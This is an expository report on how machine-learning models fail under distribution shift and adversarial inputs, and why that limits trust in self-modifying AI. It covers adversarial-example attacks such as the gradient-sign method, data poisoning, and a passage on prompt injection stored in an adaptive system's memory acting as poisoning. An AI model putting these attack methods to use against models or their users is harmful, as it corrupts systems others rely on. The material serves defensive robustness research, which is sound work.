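# Robustness to Distribution Shift and Adversarial Inputs as a Limit on Adaptive AI

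## What robustness means and which systems count as adaptive

Robustness, in machine learning, is the degree to which a trained model keeps working when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. The difference can arise on its own, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone can create it to make the model fail. Most research on both cases concerns models that developers train, release and then leave unchanged. Many newer systems change after release by storing memories, updating their parameters, writing tools for themselves and sometimes rewriting their own code. Robustness is harder for these systems because they change along with the conditions they work in.

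### What a test score measures

Write $P$ for the training distribution: the probabilities with which each pair of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$ turns up in the training data. Write $Q$ for the deployment distribution, the same probabilities for the cases a model meets in use. Distribution shift means that $P \neq Q$. The expected error of a model $f$ under $P$ is the chance that it gets a fresh case from $P$ wrong:

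$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, so developers hold back a random part of their data and measure the error rate on it. With 10,000 held-back cases, the measured rate is within about one percentage point of $R_P(f)$. But the estimate uses no data from $Q$, so a million more test cases from $P$ would not bring it any closer to $R_Q(f)$. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that the usual justification for minimising error on a sample holds only if training and test data come from the same distribution.

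The random split can also hide problems that were visible in the raw data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) cites the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes. This made the test fair in one sense, but it removed the evidence about which patterns hold across writers.

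### Three ways the data can change

No method can handle every possible shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight. The pictures would look the same as before, so no method could detect the change from them alone. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays the same, and they name shifts after the part that changes.

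Under covariate shift the inputs change while the right answer for any given input does not:

$$P(x) \neq Q(x), \quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons is in this position. If developers have unlabelled examples of the new inputs, they can retrain with each old case weighted by the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$. This works only if the old data included some cases like the new ones, because if it had no cartoons, there is nothing to give more weight to.

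Under label shift the answers become more or less common, while the cases behind each answer look the same as before:

$$P(y) \neq Q(y), \quad P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$$

Flu produces the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer coughing patients have it in July. A model trained at the winter clinic will therefore diagnose flu too often in July. Developers can correct this without new labels too, because they can estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions and its known pattern of mistakes.

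Under concept drift the relation between input and answer changes:

$$P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$$

In the textbook's example, the right name for the same soft drink depends on where in the United States the speaker is. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, because the change happens outside the data the method has seen. The remedy is to collect new labels and train further, which is one of the main practical reasons for wanting systems that keep learning after release.

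Usage varies. The textbook uses "concept shift" for what this report calls concept drift, while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. Real changes also mix the types. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) repeats a popular taxonomy that needs a final category for everything else.

### Why training prefers the wrong cue

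A small calculation shows how a model can pass a fair test and then fail in deployment. Suppose a model must answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally common, and each case contains two cues. One is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It agrees with the label in 95% of training cases and 60% of deployment cases. The other, a stable cue, agrees with the label in 80% of cases in both places. Given the label, the two cues err independently.

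| Rule | Errors per 1,000 training cases | Errors per 1,000 deployment cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the spurious cue | 50 | 400 |
| Follow the stable cue | 200 | 200 |

Ordinary training selects the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. The rule based on the spurious cue is selected because it makes 150 fewer errors per thousand training cases than the other rule. In deployment, its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, an eightfold rise in errors, while the other rule would have made half as many errors.

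Letting the model use both cues does not help. The cues disagree in 23% of training cases, and in 83% of those disagreements the spurious cue is right ($0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$ against $0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04$). The best available rule on the training data therefore sides with the spurious cue every time. In deployment the cues disagree more often, in 44% of cases, and the spurious cue is now right in only 27% of them. A model with well-calibrated confidence in training would report 83% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong. More varied data helps only in quantity: the preference flips once about 43% of the training cases come from deployment conditions, since only then does the spurious cue's average agreement drop below 80%. (One thing does work in the developer's favour. The jump in disagreements from 23% to 44% is visible without any labels, so a monitor that compared the two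 cues would notice that something had changed.)

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study the general form of this example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, and Arjovsky and colleagues built a version from real images. In their version of MNIST, a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time in both the training and test data. Its colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training conditions but 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which looks for features whose relation to the label holds across both training sets, reached 70.8% in training conditions and 66.9% on the test set. However, Kamath and colleagues found similar settings in which the practical version of this method does worse on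 changed data than ordinary training.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the phenomenon its common name and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. At least three rules (shape, position and number of white pixels) fitted the training pictures perfectly, and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended one. Similarly, a pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal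 token on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models at or near the frontier in late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Luck and general knowledge presumably explain some of that. They less easily explain why a small text-only model, trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed, beat every frontier model and the average radiologist on the held-out questions. Those questions came from the same source as the training questions and contained the same verbal cues, so holding them out did not stop the model from using those cues. Microsoft Research reported similar fragility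 in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), where leading models also changed their answers to medical questions after trivial rewording.

Whether scaling will solve the problem depends on whether the model or its training data grows. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models that match images with text. The number of parameters correlated well with ordinary recognition accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68), but had almost no correlation (0.05) with accuracy on the worst-served group in a test where both the background and a nearby object point to the wrong type of car. Training-set size correlated with worst-group accuracy at 0.41. Models trained on curated data averaged up to 25 points higher than models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data, though the two sets of models probably differed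 in other ways too. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems. A worst-group test also requires researchers to know the misleading cue in advance. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding unanticipated cues, describes that search as an ongoing challenge.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on learning

An attacker can make a model fail even when conditions have not changed. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attacks by whether they happen during or after training. After training, an attacker can craft an adversarial input, which makes the model answer wrongly without changing the model itself. A well-known example is a stop sign altered so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit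 sign. During training, an attacker can use poisoning, which corrupts the data or other material the model learns from and so produces a faulty model.

Attacks on inputs are a stricter test than distribution shift because an attacker targets the model's weaknesses, while a shift exposes them only by chance. In the two-cue example, the spurious-cue rule has 95% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test data. Robust accuracy counts a case as correct only if the model stays right under every alteration the attacker may make within a stated limit. If the attacker may change only the spurious cue, they can set it against the label every time, which reduces the spurious-cue rule's robust accuracy to zero but leaves the stable-cue rule's at 80%.

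Poisoning can change which rule training picks. Suppose a developer has good data from deployment conditions, and training on it would correctly pick the stable cue. An attacker can reverse that choice by adding cases in which the spurious cue is always right and the stable cue always wrong, once the added cases make up a sixth of the total. Subtler attacks target a few chosen cases and can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

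If a model has stopped learning, an attacker needs access to its inputs for one kind of attack and to its training data for the other. If a system keeps learning during use, access to its inputs can be enough for both, because anyone who can send it a message or leave a document where it will read it can contribute to its training data or memory. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page (prompt injection) may redirect a language model for one task, but it becomes a poisoning attack if the system saves it to memory.

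### Three levels of change after release

The lowest level is a frozen model, whose parameters and stored experience do not change after release. It can still respond to what a user wrote earlier in a conversation, but the effect ends with that conversation. A developer who ships a new version every few months is replacing one frozen model with another.

An adaptive system undergoes lasting change as a result of its own use. At the middle level, it updates its parameters or its memory. For example, a spam filter may retrain on users' reports. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes another example, Dynamic Cheatsheet, as a curated store of strategies that the system revises after each answer. The underlying language model can stay the same, so a system can be adaptive even if its parameters don't change.

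At the highest level a self-modifying system edits its own tools, code or learning process. Voyager, an early example, builds up a library of executable skills and calls on them in later tasks. The research literature mostly sorts such systems by the part that changes: *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tools and workflow. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, cover the middle and upper levels with one definition, which requires that the changes come from the system's own experience, persist, and aim at better future performance. They regarded full autonomy in this as an aspiration at the time, with most systems somewhere short of it. In symbols, their account is a recursion:

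$$S_{j+1} = u(S_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the whole system at task $j$ (its models, memory, tools and architecture), $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did, $r_j$ is the feedback it received, and $u$ is the rule that produces the next version from these. In the recursion, $u$ is fixed. A system that edits its own learning process also replaces $u$, so a good record of past updates is weaker evidence that the next update will be good.

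All this bears on testing because a score describes one model on one distribution. Let $f$ be the model that developers tested under $P$, and $f'$ the model now running under $Q$. The gap between present error and tested error splits into two parts:

$$R_Q(f') - R_P(f) = \underbrace{[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]}_{\text{the inputs changed}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f') - R_Q(f)]}_{\text{the system changed}}$$

The second part is zero for a frozen model, but it can be large for an adaptive system even if the world doesn't change. Suppose a system starts with the stable-cue rule, then updates on a batch of cases from a single site where the spurious cue happens to agree 95% of the time. It switches to the spurious-cue rule, and its error across all of deployment rises from 20% to 40%. The old test report is still accurate for the version before the update, but that version is no longer in use.

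The same arithmetic also shows why adaptation can help. If a system that relies on the spurious cue were trained on correct labels from deployment, where the cue matches the label only 60% of the time, it would learn to drop the cue and halve its error. But if the system treats its own predictions as correct labels, the cue matches them 100% of the time, and the update reinforces the system's reliance on the cue.

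The two parts of the gap do not stay separate in practice, because a system's decisions can change the cases it later meets. The textbook gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords but is no more creditworthy than before. If the lender then retrained the model on those applicants, it would be using data that the model's own decisions had distorted.

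A system that changes itself often needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The gate has to rely on tests or other learned models, which can fail in the ways just described. This is the basis for the claim examined here, that the unreliability of learned systems limits how much self-modification anyone can reasonably trust, even when the changes raise average performance.

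## Benchmark experiments on changed conditions

The most direct evidence on distribution shift comes from benchmarks. Researchers train a model under one set of conditions, test it under another and compare the scores. The model stays fixed after training, so the experiments measure only the effect of changed inputs.

### Measuring the drop

The obvious comparison is between a model's score under new conditions and its score on held-back data from the old ones. The trouble, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues explain in *WILDS* (2020), is that the new conditions may simply be harder. Suppose a model learns to detect wheat heads in photographs of European fields and then does worse on North American ones. If the American wheat grows more densely, even a model trained on American photographs would miss more of it. A fairer measure keeps the test data fixed and varies the training data:

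$$\text{drop} = R_Q(f_P) - R_Q(f_Q)$$

Here $f_P$ is the model trained under the old conditions and $f_Q$ is the same kind of model trained under the new ones. In the earlier two-cue example, error rises from 5% in training to 40% in deployment. But a model trained on deployment data would still get 20% of cases wrong, so the shift accounts for only 20 of those 35 points. This comparison needs a lot of labelled data from the new conditions, which developers usually lack. Koh and colleagues could approximate it for four of their ten datasets by training on a mixture of old and new data.

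The ten datasets in *WILDS* come from real applications, such as finding tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals. Models did substantially worse under the new conditions on all ten. Accuracy at tumour detection averaged 93.2% on the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% on a new one. However, the benchmark includes only datasets with a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues also examined real shifts that did little harm, including object recognition for driving in new locations, and left them out. *WILDS* is therefore good evidence that large drops occur in realistic tasks, but it does not estimate how common they are.

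### How far old scores predict new ones

A model's accuracy can drop even on new test data collected to match the old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They drew 10,000 images from the same website and period as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The models they tested lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best fell from 83% to 72%, a loss the researchers equated with about five years of progress.

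Chance could explain only about one point of this. A more popular suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over a decade of reuse. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder to classify. They could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images, so a detail of how people selected the photographs changed accuracy by more than ten points.

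Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the images deliberately. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. For each corruption $c$, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

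The later network ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), but only 23% fewer on average on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Corruption added about as many errors for ResNet-50 as it had for AlexNet. The test is too strict for some uses, though. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that ImageNet-C allows no prior knowledge of a corruption, even if the model encounters it many times, whereas a system driving through fog might adapt to it.

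The straight-line relationship that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data, using axes that stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98% on satellite images from later years. More data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not above it. Improving accuracy on the old data therefore dependably improved accuracy on the new data, but the gap between the two remained. By this standard, a robustness method has helped only if its models are more accurate on new data than the line predicts.

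There are exceptions, some of them important. Miller and colleagues found that tumour detectors with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes how the slope turns negative when the training labels contain mistakes, the inputs contain irrelevant features, and the models memorise the mistakes. The two-cue example also has a negative slope, because the rule that does better in training does worse in deployment. A developer who has only the old scores cannot tell which situation applies.

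### Methods for reducing the drop

Data augmentation keeps the objective of ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, and adds altered copies of the training images, for example cropped, recoloured or blended ones, with their labels unchanged. If the alterations scramble a cue, the cue stops predicting the label and training relies on it less. (Adversarial training is a relative of this method that uses alterations computed to fool the model.)

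Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective. The developer sorts the training data into groups $g$, each with its own distribution $P_g$, and minimises the loss $\ell$ of the worst-served group over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

In practice, training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the two-cue example, the cases can be split into one group where the spurious cue is right and another where it is wrong. The spurious-cue rule gets every case in the second group wrong, while the stable-cue rule gets 20% wrong in each group, so group DRO selects the stable-cue rule. That rule also gets 20% wrong on any new mixture of the two groups, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors.

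Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with standard settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, but on a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it stayed at 41.1%, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters to prevent this, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group of birds and 86.7% on the worst group of celebrities, while average accuracy fell by about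 one point. The method requires someone to know the misleading cue and label the training data by it.

Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tried on coloured digits, aims to manage without those labels. It needs training data from several environments, such as countries or hospitals. In another of their examples, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's. The right amount of confidence to place in a green background differs between the two countries, so no single way of using that feature is best in both. An animal's shape doesn't have this problem. The method therefore looks for features $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment $e$:

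$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e$$

where $R^e$ is the loss in environment $e$. Solving this exactly is usually infeasible, because each change to the features would mean finding the best classifier for every environment again. The practical version fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

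The gradient in the second term is zero if scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A model that relies on green backgrounds would be underconfident in one country and overconfident in the other, so its penalty would be positive. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that minimising the worst loss across environments cannot achieve the same result, because it amounts to reweighting them. Any weighting of the two countries' data still has between 80% and 90% of cows on pasture. Group DRO avoids this problem only if cows on sand form their own group. But invariant risk minimisation has demanding conditions too. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the method's main guarantee covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

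Pretraining is less selective. The developer first trains a network on a large, varied collection of images and then continues training on the data for the task. If the collection contains enough cows on beaches and in barns, a green background is already a weaker cue for cows when training on the task begins.

### What the comparisons found

Most specialised methods looked good in the papers that introduced them. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, suspected that inconsistent experiments explained part of this. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three procedures for choosing settings such as $\lambda$. Choosing settings is hard because held-back data from the training conditions favours settings that exploit spurious cues, and the developer is not supposed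 to have data from the test conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

Koh and colleagues found much the same with real-world shifts. In this selection of their results, the measure differs by row, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Familiar conditions, ordinary training | New conditions, ordinary training | New conditions, invariant risk minimisation | New conditions, group DRO |
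|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife-camera photos | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Land use in satellite images | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Code completion | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic online comments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The exception is toxic comments, where the "new conditions" score is the lowest accuracy on any group. Group DRO was designed for this setting, where the developers know the groups in advance and the training data includes all of them.

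The largest later comparison is by Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They ran 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets, more than 100,000 models in total. Five of their eight datasets have labelled attributes, such as the colour and size of a shape, so they could create three kinds of shift. In the first, an attribute is a spurious cue that predicts the label in 99% of training cases. In the second, some values of an attribute are rare in training, and in the third they are absent. They also combined these shifts, for instance by tying shape to colour while leaving one background colour out of training. In the test data, every combination of attributes was equally common. The other three datasets contain natural shifts and come from *WILDS*.

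Accuracy was lower on average under several shifts at once than under one, but the losses did not simply add up. A spurious cue alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts combined, and adding either of those shifts to the spurious cue made almost no further difference. The averages below are accuracies in per cent, all for ResNet-18, a small network.

| Method | Created shifts, no pretraining | Created shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, no pretraining | Natural shifts, pretrained |
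|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Augmentation (mean of four kinds) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Pretraining helped every method. Jeon and colleagues also name augmentation as the best approach overall, which fits three of the four columns, but on natural shifts without pretraining, all four kinds of augmentation did worse than using none. A plain pretrained vision transformer, a different type of network, scored 70.9% on the natural shifts, about the same as the best augmentation method (70.3%). So the later work only partly changed DomainBed's conclusion. Simple, general measures beat plain training in most settings, but methods designed for particular shifts still add little.

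### Current multimodal models

Jeon and colleagues also tried general-purpose models with no training on the task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 82.6% on the created shifts but 45.2% on the natural ones. Prompt wording greatly affected the accuracy of some models. For example, a better prompt raised LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 49% to 86% accuracy at naming simple shapes.

Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion, though it includes few controlled tests of the newest models. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares specialised methods with ordinary training on tasks that combine several kinds of input. The shifts include new kitchens, new motor speeds and a move to another language and culture. The specialised methods performed only marginally better. The paper acknowledges that all methods were lightly tuned and argues that this handicaps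 them equally. The handicap is probably larger for methods with more settings, but it seems unlikely to hide a large advantage.

*RemoteShield* (2026) summarises studies in which models that answer questions about images changed their answers when the image was degraded or the question was reworded without changing its meaning. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) adds that benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically, so nobody knows precisely how large the effect of rewording is. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), pretraining has generally made models more robust than earlier architectures, but long inputs and conversations with many turns remain difficult shifts for language models.

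### Declining to answer

A system that cannot handle an unfamiliar input might still detect it and abstain. Developers usually score each input's familiarity, using a measure such as the model's confidence in its best answer or the input's distance from the training examples. They set a threshold on held-out data so that most familiar inputs pass. The system refers any input that does not pass to a person or uses a safe default.

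In the two-cue example, a model trained on both cues is 99% confident when they agree and 83% confident when they disagree, so with a 90% confidence threshold it abstains whenever they disagree. In deployment it then answers 56% of cases and gets 14% of those wrong, compared with 40% if it answers every case. However, its confidence implies an error rate of only about 1%. The remaining errors occur when both cues are wrong, because the cues then agree and the shift is not visible.

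Another difficulty is that a model should not abstain on every unfamiliar input. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that is shown a dog in a raincoat and a fox. It should recognise the dog and reject the fox, although the fox may look more like the training pictures. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have not settled on a best practice for detecting shifts in complex data such as images.

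### Robots and changes during a task

A robot acts over many steps, and conditions can change between them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests this in simulation with 17 robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and usually a written instruction into movements. It applies 22 shifts before the task starts and 20 during it, such as moving an object or blocking a camera.

Without shifts, the policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of attempts. Shifts set up in advance reduced this to 34–71%, and shifts during the task reduced it to 35–82%. Some policies still made a grasping motion after the experimenters had removed the object, or followed nearly the same path when the instruction was meaningless. Among the highest-scoring policies, scores without shifts were a poor guide to scores with them. Five policies scored between 97% and 98.5% without shifts, but between 56% and 71% with shifts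 set up in advance.

Whether a change did more harm before the start or midway through the task depended on what was changed. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the experimenters moved the target container before the start, and 29% when they moved it midway. With camera changes, it succeeded 6% of the time when the change came before the start and 61% when it came midway, perhaps because it had already done part of the task with a normal view.

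*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also compares ways of recovering from a disturbance. Replaying the planned movements lowered success for all five policies tested. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of them, to within about four points of their undisturbed scores, but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. This is encouraging evidence for abstention, since pausing is a form of it. But the experimenters caused the disturbance, so the robot did not need to detect it.

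Combined shifts were far more damaging here than in image classification. Some pairs reduced success to 9–13%, even though each shift alone left it at 70% or higher. One policy succeeded 70% of the time under one shift and 94% under another. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 66% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. However, all five policies scored close to 12.5%, the result of succeeding at one of the eight test tasks and failing the other seven, so these combinations may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. Other pairs are less suspect. One policy that coped well with a moved container and with a failed action separately succeeded only 23% of the time when both happened.

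In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Many robust methods for it maximise reward in the worst of a set of possible environments, much as group DRO minimises loss in the worst group. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 variations of simulated control tasks. Both kinds of method did worse as the shifts became more severe, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the most severe. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of shift they were designed for. When several shifts coincided, two of the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores.

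The size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect. Chen and colleagues trained a robot policy to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under their largest change in gravity but 33% under their strongest image blur. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much as the blur but barely reduced its performance. Methods that scored highly could also behave unsafely. On a drawer-opening task, two methods scored 99.6%, but one stayed within the robot's joint limits in 84% of attempts and the other in none.

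### What a benchmark cannot show

The makers of a benchmark choose its shifts in advance, and a method can improve on those without improving on others. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, extra training on shifted demonstrations raised one policy's average success on new tasks from 48% to 70%. But training and testing used the same five types of shift, and more than two-thirds of the gain came from one of them, obstacles in the robot's path. With a changed camera position, the policy still succeeded only 21% of the time.

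Evidence is mixed on whether robustness to one shift carries over to others. Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the rest, but they created nearly all their shifts from labelled attributes of the same five datasets. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that withstood corrupted images did not withstand a change of dataset. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

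Large pretraining sets also make it hard to know whether test conditions are new to a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C so that the benchmark would test models on new ones. But a pretraining set of billions of public images almost certainly includes fog and blur, and may include the benchmark's own pictures. If a model's score barely drops, either it generalises well or the conditions were not new to it, and outsiders usually cannot tell which because they cannot inspect the training data. GPT-4o's results would fit the second explanation, since it did well on simple shapes and celebrity faces but badly on satellite images and tissue slides, which are probably much rarer online.

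## Attack experiments on image classifiers and game-playing programs

Attack experiments test a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so they come closer than shift benchmarks to measuring its worst-case performance.

### Small changes with large effects

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals.

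Random noise harms image classifiers far less than changes chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, the chosen changes reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits barely legible to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. When images were altered to fool one small network, a similar network also misclassified 20% of them, while somewhat stronger random noise caused it no errors. Because attacks can transfer this way, an attacker can prepare one on their own model and use it on someone else's.

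Most later work states the attacker's problem with a fixed limit on the size of the change:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $\theta$ its parameters and $\delta$ the change to the image $x$. The constraint prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$, which is often 8 steps on a scale of 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ pixel values by a weight of typical size $m$ and adding up the results. If every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. An image in CIFAR-10,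 a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so moving them all in the direction that raises the score has about 55 times the effect of moving them at random.

Their attack applies this idea to neural networks in a single step, using the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

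A network that misclassified about 1% of ordinary digits misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by the attack, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The explanation given for the attack's success assumes that networks behave almost linearly around each image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found networks much less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

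### Training on attacks

One remedy is to train on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack, and the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that when the limit on changes to the image was large, networks trained this way learned to handle that one attack but had no resistance to attacks that took several smaller steps.

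Mądry and colleagues therefore defined the goal of training as the lowest loss under the worst permitted change:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has the same form as group DRO, but it trains against the worst change to each image instead of the worst-served group. For each batch of training images, the procedure starts from a random change within the limit. It then takes several small steps that increase the loss, trimming any pixel change that exceeds the limit after each step, and updates the model's parameters on the altered images. It must compute new attacks for the next batch because the model has changed.

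This search is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that the search comes close.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven attack steps per image. Each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training took roughly eight times as much computation. It also required larger networks, since very small ones assigned every image to the same class. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy reached 45.8%, which the researchers called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

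### Why defences looked stronger than they were

Researchers reported higher robust accuracy, with less computation, for many other defences of the period. But they measure robust accuracy by running attacks, and an attack may fail because it is a poor one, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

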